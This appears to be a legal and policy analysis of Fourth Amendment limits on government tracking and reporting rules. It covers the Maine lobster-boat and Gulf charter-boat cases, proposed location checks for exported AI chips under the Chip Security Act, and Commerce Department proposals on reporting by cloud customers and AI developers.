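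The Fifth Circuit had reached a very different result in *Mexican Gulf v. U.S. Dept. of Comm* (2023). The Commerce Department, which also administers export controls on chips, had issued the rule in that case. It required charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico, which typically take six to eight passengers fishing or sightseeing, to report their positions at least hourly, year-round, with limited exceptions for boats in port or out of the water. Owners, who typically netted roughly $26,000 a year, had to pay about $3,000 for the equipment and $40 to $75 a month for service.

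The court set the rule aside mainly because the department lacked the power to issue it. No provision of the federal fishing statute mentioned GPS reporting. The government relied on a clause that let it require equipment to help enforce the statute, but a boat's position does not show what anyone caught or with what gear. Captains already had to declare each trip in advance and report their catch. When the judges asked for one example of a false report, the government's lawyer could not give one.

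Several people had commented that tracking would violate their Fourth Amendment rights, but the department answered as if they were worried about leaks of confidential business data. The court held that this was an independent reason to strike the rule down, because an agency must respond to significant comments, even when the commenters are not legal experts.

The appeals court also discussed the Fourth Amendment at length. The trial judge had treated fishing in general as closely regulated. The appeals court said judges must not define an industry so broadly, and it looked at charter boats alone, which account for about 0.2 percent of fishing in the Gulf. The government had no evidence of a history of warrantless searches of charter boats, of similar state rules, or of any danger to the public. The court concluded that charter fishing was not closely regulated. It was also "not so sure"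 that commercial fishing was, since the rulings the government cited were all older than Burger.

Without the exception, the government would have had to justify tracking every boat all the time without a warrant. Two of the three judges had "serious concerns" that this was unconstitutional and said that the rule "very likely violated" the Fourth Amendment, but they stated twice that they were not deciding the question. They relied on these doubts to read the fishing statute narrowly, because courts avoid readings that raise serious constitutional problems. The third judge agreed that the rule was unlawful but joined only some of the administrative-law reasoning.

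The Maine and Gulf decisions do not directly contradict each other. The Fifth Circuit considered whether charter boats were closely regulated, but the First Circuit did not decide that question for lobster boats because the lobstermen had conceded it. In a footnote, the First Circuit left open whether Patel had changed the standard for closely regulated industries. If Thompson had not conceded that lobstering was closely regulated, the court would have had to decide whether it belonged with mining and gun dealing or with charter fishing.

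The two courts seem to view tracking differently. The Fifth Circuit used Carpenter as a guide to how much privacy boat owners could expect, and called hourly tracking a "massive privacy cost", although the Gulf rule required positions far less often than Maine's does for a moving boat. The First Circuit regarded Maine's minute-by-minute record as minimally intrusive.

The charter-boat ruling is also a procedural warning to agencies. It matters whether Congress has clearly authorized tracking, as it did for trucks, and whether the agency has evidence that the reports it already receives are unreliable.

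### The appeal to the Supreme Court

In March 2026 Thompson asked the Supreme Court to hear his case. His lawyers, from the Pacific Legal Foundation, argued that the appeals courts disagreed about searches that reach private property outside business hours and areas. In Rush v. Obledo (1985), the Ninth Circuit let California inspect home day cares without a warrant, but only during opening hours and in the rooms used for child care. In Taylor v. City of Saginaw (2021), the Sixth Circuit held that chalking a car's tires for parking enforcement is a search. It refused to apply the Burger test because the exception "applies to industries, not objects". Garrison and colleagues argued that a boat on a family outing was likewise outside the regulated business. They claimed that courts were also split over whether the property rule from Jones limits what counts as a reasonable administrative search.

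Maine answered that neither split existed. It argued that Jones determines when a search has happened, and that the Burger test then determines whether the search is reasonable. Maine had already conceded that a search had happened. Rush came before Burger, and Frey and colleagues read it as an ordinary finding that an inspection law was too broad, a problem the third part of the test would now cover. Taylor was about city parking, which is not a closely regulated industry. The state also called the case a poor one for settling these questions, because the word "trespass" appeared in none of Thompson's First Circuit briefs and he had conceded that lobstering was closely regulated.

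Thompson's lawyers, Garrison and colleagues, replied in July. In their *Petitioner's Reply Brief*, they wrote that Thompson had cited *Jones* and *Carpenter* throughout, and that the First Circuit had understood and rejected the argument. They considered the concessions an advantage because only questions of law remained. They also pointed out that the same commission mandate applied to nine other Atlantic states.

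Maine had the stronger argument about whether the courts were split, because none of the cases Thompson cited had applied Jones to decide whether a search of a closely regulated business was reasonable. But Rush shows that a court can treat a trade as closely regulated and still limit inspections to the times and places where the trade goes on. The First Circuit did not discuss Rush, and a business that relied on it in another court might do better than Thompson did.

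The Supreme Court refused to hear the case on October 5, 2026. The refusal lets Maine keep tracking lobstermen with federal permits, who number about 1,200 according to a Pacific Legal Foundation figure in ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026). A refusal sets no precedent and does not mean that the justices agreed with the First Circuit. The Court chooses most of the cases it hears, and four justices must vote to take one. The justices may have thought that the rule was valid, that the lower courts did not really disagree, or that the concessions made the case too awkward.

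The timing also reveals little. The Court sometimes sends a pending case back to a lower court to reconsider in light of a new ruling, and it did not do so here, although it had decided Chatrie three months earlier. But Chatrie was about whether the police had conducted a search, and Maine had never disputed that its tracking was a search.

The First Circuit's decision still binds federal trial courts in Maine, Massachusetts, New Hampshire, Rhode Island and Puerto Rico. Courts elsewhere can choose whether to follow it. In Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, a business challenging a tracking rule could cite the Fifth Circuit's narrow view of what counts as a closely regulated industry, and would start in a much stronger position than Thompson did.

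## Chip location checks: the Chip Security Act

Maine's lobster-boat rule rests on the idea that the owner of regulated equipment must let others check where it is, and the Chip Security Act would extend that idea to AI chips. The bill would require far less detail than Maine does and would cover only chips that leave the United States. Those two limits are its main protection against a Fourth Amendment challenge.

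### What the bill requires

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version. The wording has changed several times since. Rehman quotes the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify, as far as practicable, whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern".

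An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), defines covered chips by their export-control classifications, which take in the most powerful AI chips and the computers that contain them. Commerce could narrow the definition to products marketed for AI data centers. The draft lists four kinds of mechanism that would qualify:

- periodic audits or inventories at the site where the chip is supposed to be
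- periodic certifications by an American company that it still controls all of its chips
- "ping-based" checks, which time how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server
- any other method that Commerce finds can establish a chip's location with significant confidence

Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an operator who knew the date could move incriminating equipment before the auditors came.

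The duty to report has grown. Under the July 2025 draft, a license holder would have had to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) if it received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. The March 2026 text would require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. A chip could therefore trigger a report simply by staying offline long enough. Commerce would also be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of the location and user of every exported chip.

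Commerce would then have two years from enactment to study stronger mechanisms, and up to two more to require any it considered appropriate. The 2025 draft required the department to weigh their cost, effect on performance, any new security vulnerabilities, and how easily someone could defeat them. The draft appears to delete earlier instructions to study ways to verify workloads and to alter illegally acquired chips.

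### From committee to the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. A week earlier, according to Bloomberg Government, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

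According to a July news item reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office, the manager's amendment to the Senate's annual defense bill, a package of changes agreed by the bill's leaders, would include the Chip Security Act. It would also include two other bills, one restricting sales of top AI chips to China and one restricting sales of chipmaking equipment. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that the Senate Banking chair's endorsement on December 3 was the last approval needed, and expected the text of the defense package within days. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Chip Security Act has a good chance of becoming law. It had not become law by December 4, and the negotiators may have changed its wording.

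### Timing a signal

The ping, the least familiar of the four mechanisms, uses a technique engineers call delay-based location verification. A trusted server, known as a landmark, sends a message to the chip. The chip identifies itself by signing its reply with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled for at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within about 1,000 km of the server. Each extra millisecond of round-trip time adds about 100 km to the limit.

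Detours and slow equipment can make a chip seem farther from the server than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer, because no signal travels faster than light. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, judged the method harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise.

The forum post *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* shows how loose the distance limit can be. If signals on real networks take 0.03 milliseconds per kilometer, six times the theoretical minimum, a 6-millisecond round trip means the chip is about 100 km away. But a regulator who wants proof has to assume the fastest possible signal, which shows only that the chip is within 600 km.

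How tight this limit must be depends on geography. A chip that responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be on the Chinese mainland, which is roughly 2,000 km away. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a chip there would have to respond to a local server within about 1.5 milliseconds to prove it is not in China. The system therefore needs servers near the places where chips are supposed to be.

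*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from the Georgetown University research center CSET, concluded that the best approach would be a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up on the leads it generates. The system would also raise smugglers' costs, but the report warned that the system's shortcomings had received too little attention. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET estimates that the pings are accurate to about 20 miles at best. A ping cannot reliably tell neighboring data centers apart or show who is using a chip.

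A smuggler who extracted a chip's secret key could also have another machine answer from the approved location. Tee and Happel propose in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that each chip be identified by small variations in its hardware rather than by a secret key. Their prototype recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

### What Nvidia has built

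Nvidia already has its own system, Fleet Intelligence, which covers more than 100,000 data-center chips. Customers can use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the system. Nvidia did not give a start date or say what would happen to a company that refused.

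A small program on each server sends data to Nvidia's cloud service. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates location from this data and from signal delays. According to Nvidia's technical description for developers, the program is read-only and its source code is public. Daily cryptographic checks can confirm that a chip is genuine and its configuration is unaltered, but only on the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older chips such as the H100 can join the system without that check.

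Nvidia built the tool to help customers manage their machines, so it also collects data on power use, temperature, faults and how busy each chip is. A regulator checking only which country a chip was in would need almost none of that data.

*US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, an August 2025 Reuters report carried by The Citizen, described officials hiding trackers in selected shipments of AI servers, sometimes with a warrant and sometimes with a company's consent. Resellers in China said they searched servers for the devices. The Chip Security Act would be more open, since every exporter would know about the checks, but it would apply to everyone and not only to suspects.

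### Security objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America reports that Nvidia's representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that of course the company could implement the tracking, though they never put this in writing.

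Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes the stronger objection that location means little without context. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. That is true, and it is one reason BIS adopted its remote-access rule. But the bill's purpose is to find diverted hardware, and a chip that should be in Singapore but whose location cannot be verified still gives investigators a lead. Senator Tom Cotton's office conceded in March, in a letter it published, that "no tool is foolproof".

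Critics also fear that location checks would create a back door into the chips. They compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device designed to let law enforcement read the messages it encrypted. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that a location check gives nobody a decryption key. It adds that companies would hold the location data and notify officials only if they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

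The reply about the Clipper Chip is convincing on its own point, but any software that answers outside messages gives attackers something new to probe. The reply about surveillance fits the 2025 drafts better than the March 2026 text, which would require a report even when a check was inconclusive. These disputes could also matter in court, because judges consider how much a search achieves when deciding whether it is reasonable, as the Supreme Court did with random license checks in Prouse.

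### Whose rights are at stake?

A chip designer has Fourth Amendment rights, but the bill would barely affect them. Requiring the company to add software to its own product is a design rule, not a search of the company, and its reports to BIS would fall under the lenient Morton Salt standard.

A chip designer's customers might have a better claim. Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds is currently a private condition of doing business, but if a statute ordered the checks, Nvidia would be acting for the government, as the railroads did in Skinner when they tested their workers for drugs. The Court treated even the tests that federal rules merely authorized as government action, because the government had encouraged them and wanted the results. A customer might argue that Nvidia's current program, announced three days before a Senate hearing, is also government action, but political pressure is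 a weaker link to the government than a regulation.

Most of the customers affected by the bill would be foreign firms abroad, which have almost no constitutional protection. In Verdugo-Urquidez, American agents working with Mexican police searched two homes in Mexico belonging to a man the United States was already holding for trial. The Supreme Court held that "the people" in the Fourth Amendment means members of the national community and others with a sufficient connection to the country, which a few days in an American jail did not provide. Justice Anthony Kennedy joined the opinion but gave more weight to the difficulty of applying the warrant rule abroad. A foreign cloud company with substantial operations in the United States would have a stronger argument than the prisoner did, though its servers would still be overseas.

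The Court went further in Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society (2020), a case about conditions on public health grants. It held that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Affiliation with an American group does not change this, because the affiliate is a separate legal entity. If courts applied this reasoning to searches, an American cloud company that owned its Malaysian servers through a Malaysian subsidiary might not be able to object on the subsidiary's behalf.

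An American company that owned servers abroad in its own name would keep its Fourth Amendment rights, but they would protect it less than at home. In *In re Terrorist Bombings of U.S. Embassies in East Africa* (2008), which concerned the search of an American citizen's home in Nairobi, the Second Circuit held that officials did not need a warrant overseas but that the search still had to be reasonable. A court would therefore weigh the government's interest in finding diverted chips against the intrusion on the owner, which would be slight if the check revealed only a rough location, as a ping does.

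### At the border

Exports also cross the border, where the government's power to search is greatest. In United States v. Ramsey (1977), customs officers opened letters from Thailand without a warrant and found heroin. The Supreme Court held that searches at the border are reasonable simply because they take place there. Ramsey involved incoming mail, but several appeals courts, including the Fourth Circuit in United States v. Oriakhi (1995), have applied the same rule to people and goods leaving the country.

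Officials could therefore open a crate of servers at a port and check, without suspicion, that each chip had its required mechanism. It is less clear that the border power would justify a location ping from a chip in a Johor data center three years later. United States v. Kolsuz (2018) suggests that the power extends somewhat beyond the port. Agents had caught a man at an airport near Washington trying to take gun parts to Turkey without an export license, then spent a month examining his phone at another site. The Fourth Circuit treated the examination as a border search because it was connected to the export offense, but required some suspicion of him in particular.

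A routine check on every exported chip is not based on such suspicion. The government would do better to treat pings after export as part of a regulatory program and rely on the border cases only for inspections before departure. The distinction matters mainly for American owners, since most foreign owners have no Fourth Amendment claim.

### Is a server's location private?

After Chatrie, the government could not defend location checks by arguing that a rough location is too small an intrusion to matter. It would have to argue that a server's approximate location is not protected at all.

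The government would have a good argument that a location check is not a search. Unlike a phone, a server sits in a data center for years, and its exporter has usually told the government where it is going. A ping accurate to 20 miles could not identify the building, just as the beeper in Karo could not show which storage locker held the ether. Dow suggests that commercial secrecy alone does not turn an observation into a search, even if a map of all a company's chips would reveal its capacity and plans.

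The property test would also favor the government if the mechanism was in the chip when the customer bought it, as the beeper was in Karo's can. Chips that customers already own raise a harder question. Suppose an American company wanted to move its servers from one foreign country to another, and Commerce required it to install new tracking software first. The software would be added after the company took possession of the servers, as the GPS device was in Jones. But nobody would have to touch the servers, and Justice Alito noted in Jones that courts had struggled to apply trespass law to unwanted electronic contact with computers. Asking the owner to install the software itself would avoid the trespass question but not the privacy question.

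### Consent as the price of a license

The government could also argue that a company that accepts an export license agrees to its conditions. According to Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Commerce has already made one type of authorization for foreign data centers depend on the applicant's ability to show that chips had stayed in the approved country, and it named delay-based checks as one way to show this. That authorization was part of a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would rescind.

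Companies may be glad to agree. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Nvidia's tool if that helped its customers get approval for chips (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

Several Supreme Court decisions support the government. In Buttfield v. Stranahan (1904), a case about imported tea, the Court held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), a pesticide maker had given the EPA trade secrets to register its products. The Court held that the company could not claim compensation for disclosures that the law allowed when it submitted them.

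But the government cannot treat every permission to do business as a special benefit. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), it argued that raisin growers who chose to sell raisins had accepted a duty to hand over part of their crop. The Court disagreed, saying that selling produce was not a special government benefit and that raisins, unlike pesticides, were not dangerous. Both Horne and the pesticide case were about compensation for property, so they apply to searches only by analogy. By that analogy, exporting a controlled chip is closer to registering a pesticide, while selling one to a domestic customer is closer to selling raisins.

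In Birchfield v. North Dakota (2016), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make it a crime for a driver to refuse a warrantless blood test, because there must be a limit to what people consent to by driving. States may still treat driving on public roads as consent to alcohol tests and suspend the license of a driver who refuses. A court might likewise ask whether a condition on an export license is closely related to the license. A condition that lets the government confirm an exported chip's location is obviously related to the decision to allow the export. A condition that opened the exporter's American offices to inspectors, or gave officials its customers' files, would be much harder to justify on that ground.

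An exporter's signature on a license condition binds the exporter, but it does not obviously bind an American company that buys the chips secondhand abroad. Some exports also go out under exceptions that require no individual license. Commerce could reduce these gaps by requiring sellers to include the condition in every contract of sale. Even a signed condition may not be enough, as the Kansas kennel case shows.

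### Chips that stay in the United States

Faisal reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, described its aim as tagging "any chip that leaves the United States". If Congress extended the requirement to chips that stay, the government could not rely on the border power, the rule about foreigners abroad, or most of the argument from licenses for those chips, since nobody needs a federal license to own an AI chip.

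If the mechanism came with the chip and showed only the chip's region, a court could well decide that no search had occurred. But no court has ruled on such a system, and a regulator would be unwise to rely on that argument alone. AI compute is probably not a closely regulated industry, so an owner who objected would normally be entitled to precompliance review. The safest domestic rule would let owners prove their chips' location by any reasonable method and challenge a demand before paying a penalty. Congress would also need to authorize the checks expressly, given how the Fifth Circuit treated the Commerce Department's charter-boat rule.

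Individual owners would have the strongest objections. The 2025 draft would let Commerce limit the law to data-center products, but some powerful graphics cards for gamers have also fallen under export controls. Karo protects the inside of a house from this kind of monitoring. A ping accurate to 20 miles would not show that a chip was in a particular house, but a ping combined with an internet address might. A chip in a laptop travels with its owner, so frequent checks would produce records similar to those in Carpenter and Chatrie.

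### More precise tracking and remote shutdown

Greater precision would weaken the government's case even for companies. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes chips with built-in GPS and systems that could show where and when a chip is in use. If a system placed a chip in a particular room of a private building, officials would learn something they could not learn from outside. Constant reports of how busy each chip was would show when a developer was training a model, information that has little to do with smuggling.

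Fleet Intelligence already collects data of this kind, so the strength of the privacy argument would depend largely on what the government received. If Nvidia told BIS only whether a chip had passed its location check, the argument would stay weak. If Commerce required all the data, an American owner could argue that the government was monitoring its operations. The lobster-boat ruling would then help the government less, because Maine's devices collected only time and position.

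Switching off a chip remotely would interfere with the owner's use of it as well as revealing information, so it would probably be a seizure. The closest precedent may be Al Haramain Islamic Foundation v. Department of the Treasury (2012), in which the Ninth Circuit held that the government should have obtained a warrant before freezing the assets of an Oregon charity accused of supporting terrorism, even though national security was at stake.

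An owner could also claim a right to a hearing under the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking property without due process. In Calero-Toledo v. Pearson Yacht Leasing (1974), the Supreme Court allowed officials to seize a yacht before any hearing, partly because the owner could have sailed it away. In United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property (1993), it generally required notice and a hearing before the government seized land, since land cannot be moved. A chip on its way to a smuggler could disappear as the yacht could have. But if the chip were installed in a Virginia data center and its owner had missed a reporting deadline, the government would have trouble explaining why it could not wait for a hearing.

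The 2025 draft would neither have directed Commerce to require a kill switch nor forbidden it from doing so, and the department could consider one in its later study of stronger mechanisms. If Commerce required one, a foreign owner abroad would have little constitutional ground to object.

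## Cloud customer reporting: the Commerce Department's proposed rules of 2024

A location check can show that a chip is still in Johor, but not who is renting time on it. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed two rules to deal with that. One would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any who trained very large models. The other would have required AI developers and the owners of large clusters to report on themselves. Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version of either, but both are detailed enough to compare with what courts have said about reports on bank customers, Airbnb hosts and the owners of companies.

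### Checking who the customer is

The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, rested partly on an order that President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*. That order addressed hacking by foreign attackers, who rent American servers, use them briefly and move on before investigators catch up. Foreign resellers of cloud services may keep no record of these customers.

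The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networking on which customers run their own software, including free trials. Each provider would have kept a written program for identifying customers. Under the program, it would have collected each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and telephone number, and the internet addresses from which the customer used the account. The provider would also have had to verify foreign customers' identities well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were, and to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. Commerce left out national identity numbers because commenters persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome.

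Only foreign customers needed verification. The Bureau accepted that a provider cannot tell who is foreign without asking everyone, so it expected providers to collect basic information from all prospective customers. The other duties did not apply if the customer and all of its "beneficial owners" were American. A beneficial owner was anyone who had substantial control over the customer or owned at least 25 percent of it. An American startup with a foreign investor who owned a quarter of its shares would therefore have gone through the checks.

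Most of this information would have stayed with the cloud company. Each year the company would have sent Commerce a certification that described its program and gave the number of its customers, a list of its foreign resellers, and details of any foreign accounts it had failed to verify. The rules would also have let Commerce require a company to hand over its written program within ten days, assess the company's compliance "at its sole discretion as to time and manner", and ask for an audit.

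### Reporting large training runs

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added a second part to the January proposal. A cloud company would have had 15 days to tell Commerce about any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The report would have contained the same identifying details, including the date and time of each log-in, along with the training run's estimated number of operations, its start and end dates, and the kind of chip used. It would also have described how the customer protected its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and listed any of the customer's security breaches in the previous four years that had exposed weights or source code.

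Commerce could then ask for more information about "activities or risks that present concerns to U.S. national security". The proposal did not limit the number of these requests, and it limited their subject only by that phrase.

The duty to report depended on what the cloud company knew, and knowledge included being aware of a high probability or deliberately avoiding the facts. In one of the Bureau's examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits. The company must report if it has reason to believe that the developer will spend the credits on training a covered model. A company could often work this out from the contract. If it had to look at the computation itself, the constitutional problem would be different and harder.

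The proposal set no numerical threshold for reporting. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions in "interpretive rules" and update them as the technology advanced. Those rules would have been easy to challenge in court. An agency can issue an interpretive rule without public comment because it only explains existing duties. A threshold that decides who must report, with up to 20 years in prison for a willful violation, looks much more like a new duty.

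i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, said that the proposal had fatal flaws and expressed "grave concerns" about privacy and the effects on its industry. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, written at CSET, supported the identity checks despite their limitations, but advised the Bureau to delay the training-report requirement until allied countries had agreed to matching rules.

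### Developers reporting on themselves

The proposal that followed in September, the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), left the cloud companies' customers out of it. Any American person or company would have had to notify the Bureau every quarter if it did either of the following, or planned to within six months:

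- carry out a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquire or build a cluster whose machines were networked at more than 300 gigabits per second and could in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second

A cluster at that limit, running at full speed, would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations. It would contain about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, measured by their speed in 8-bit arithmetic, at which they are fastest. The export rule of November 2026 applies starting at about 760 H100s.

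After a company notified the Bureau, the Bureau would send it questions, which it would have 30 days to answer. The questions would have to cover the company's training activities, its physical and computer security, who owned and held the model weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to confirm this for seven more quarters. The Bureau thought that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, and estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year.

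For its proposed rule on reporting by AI developers, Commerce relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the President collect information about industries that support national defense. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security had already used the Act in January 2024 to send a mandatory survey to companies that it believed were developing the kind of AI models the rule would cover. The Act requires the government to keep business information confidential unless the President finds that withholding it would harm national defense. Congress has to renew most of the Act every few years, so a reporting rule based on it could lapse if Congress does not renew it.

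### What became of the proposals

Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which removed the stated basis for the training reports, the duties concerning foreign resellers, and the September proposal. The rescission did not affect Trump's 2021 order, so the identity checks lost less of their basis than the rest.

In November 2026, the administration took its own approach to the problem of foreign customers, using export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's interim rule on remote access covers a data center abroad even if it starts supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese-headquartered companies only after its chips have arrived. Operators therefore have to track those customers' total use, and Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves those customers from the rest. The public can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

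The license requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau's old position that remote access is not an export still holds in part. The license requirement therefore appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips kept in Virginia, although the January 2024 proposal would have covered it. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would extend the export-control statute to remote access.

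### Reports about bank customers

The Supreme Court approved customer reporting by banks in California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974). The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the Treasury Department require banks to keep copies of customers' checks and to report certain transactions. The Treasury set the threshold for reporting domestic transactions at $10,000 in cash. A bankers' association, a bank, some depositors and the American Civil Liberties Union sued, and lost by six votes to three.

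The Court reasoned that a bank that only keeps records has disclosed nothing, since officials still need a subpoena or similar process to see them. Reporting did disclose information, but the bank was itself a party to the transactions, and the rule covered only "abnormally large transactions in currency", for which the bank already had most of the facts. The Court also upheld reports of money moving in and out of the country, relying on Congress's power over foreign commerce. It did not decide whether a depositor could object to the domestic reports, because no depositor in the case had claimed to deal in such large sums.

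Justices Lewis Powell and Harry Blackmun cast two of the six votes. Powell wrote separately that a "significant extension" of the reporting would trouble him, because financial transactions can reveal a lot about a person's associations and beliefs.

The training reports resemble the $10,000 rule because they would concern unusually large transactions, the cloud company is a party to each one, and the customers are foreign. Some of the reports' contents are less comparable. Cloud companies told Commerce that they had no uniform set of customer data, though they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. They would have no business reason to collect a customer's history of security breaches, so a company could fairly say that the government was using it to question its customers.

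### Monthly reports on Airbnb hosts

New York City passed a law in 2018 that would have required Airbnb and similar platforms to send the city a monthly report on all their short-term rentals there, to help it find illegal hotels. The reports would have listed each rental's address, the host's name and contact details, the number of days rented, and the fees. Airbnb and a competitor, HomeAway, sued before the law took effect, and in January 2019 Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal trial court in Manhattan blocked it with a preliminary injunction.

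Relying on the Patel litigation over hotel registers, Engelmayer held that the platforms had their own Fourth Amendment interest in their host records, which they kept from rivals and had good reason to keep private. The city compared its law to an administrative subpoena, which faces a lenient test, but he found that the law made no attempt to limit its demands to hosts the city had some reason to look at. In the days of paper records, he wrote, making a whole industry copy and hand over its files on every local customer each month would have been "unthinkable".

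The city then turned to subpoenas. In 2020 it settled with Airbnb and adopted a narrower law, which required quarterly reports that left out many occasional rentals. Since 2023 it has required hosts to register with the city and platforms to check the registration before taking a booking. A compute law could copy this arrangement by having large customers register with Commerce and requiring the cloud company only to check that a registration was valid.

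Engelmayer's decision is one trial judge's prediction of who would win, and some older authority supports the opposite result. In Whalen v. Roe (1977), the Supreme Court upheld a New York law under which the state received a copy of every prescription for certain dangerous drugs, about 100,000 a month, and stored the patients' names on computer. The challengers were patients and doctors, and the Court refused to extend the Fourth Amendment as far as they wanted. Employers also report every worker's wages to the Internal Revenue Service, and no one thinks they could get an injunction against that requirement.

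So bulk reporting cannot be unconstitutional in itself. The prescription law dealt with dangerous, heavily regulated drugs, and wage reports concern income that workers must declare anyway. Short-term rentals had neither feature, and neither do most cloud accounts, which host things like websites and payroll software. A monthly list of every cloud customer would be close to what New York wanted from Airbnb. A list of only the customers training models above 10^26 operations would be short, and it would matter much less that the reports were monthly.

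### Reports on who owns a company

A recent federal appeals decision favors the government. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed to stop criminals from hiding behind anonymous companies, requires companies to tell the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network who their beneficial owners are. Its definition of a beneficial owner, based on substantial control or 25 percent ownership, is essentially the one Commerce used in January 2024.

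A small-business association and one of its members, Isaac Winkles, challenged the Corporate Transparency Act. According to Thomson Reuters' *11th Circuit Upholds Corporate Transparency Act*, a trial judge in Alabama struck it down in 2024 because he thought Congress had no power over the "non-commercial act of incorporation". On December 16, 2025, the Eleventh Circuit reversed him in an opinion by Judge Andrew Brasher, concluding that the Act "facially regulates economic activity" (quoted in Bloomberg Government, *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup*, 2025). The court also rejected the Fourth Amendment claim (Hardy, Granwell and Danch, *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of Corporate Transparency Act*, 2025).

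That result fits Morton Salt and California Bankers. The Act requires every covered company to report the same few facts about itself, and no official chooses which companies must report. But the challenges were facial, as Cranfill Sumner's *The Eleventh Circuit Upholds the CTA, But the Compliance Picture Remains Unsettled* points out, so a company with an unusual reason for secrecy could still object to how the law applied to it.

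The decision supports the September proposal, under which companies would have reported on themselves, more than the January one. But it does suggest that a court would not be shocked by a question about who owns a cloud customer.

The ruling has had little practical effect. Greenberg Traurig's *CTA UPDATE* explains that the Treasury had already exempted domestic companies and American owners from reporting, and that the exemption stands. In September 2026, Sanneh's *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* reported that the Treasury was preparing a new rule on how banks must identify the owners behind their clients. The government therefore now depends mainly on banks' own checks to identify the owners of American companies.

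### The cloud company's rights and the customer's

A cloud company has a right in its own customer list, but a weak one. Under Morton Salt, it cannot resist a relevant and definite demand that Congress has authorized, but it can insist on a chance to contest the demand before it is punished. The January proposal offered less. A company accused of a violation could petition the Secretary of Commerce within 30 days, and the Secretary, who would also be on the prosecuting side, would decide. The ruling would come too late for the company to comply, as under the Texas law in Spirit Aerosystems.

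Commerce could answer that a company is free to sue before the rule takes effect, as Airbnb did. That is a fair answer for the standard contents of a report, which everyone would know in advance, but not for the follow-up requests. Each request would be a new demand, due in 15 days, on a subject the Bureau chose, so no earlier lawsuit could have tested it. The September proposal had the same weakness, since the Bureau's questions "may not be limited to" the listed topics.

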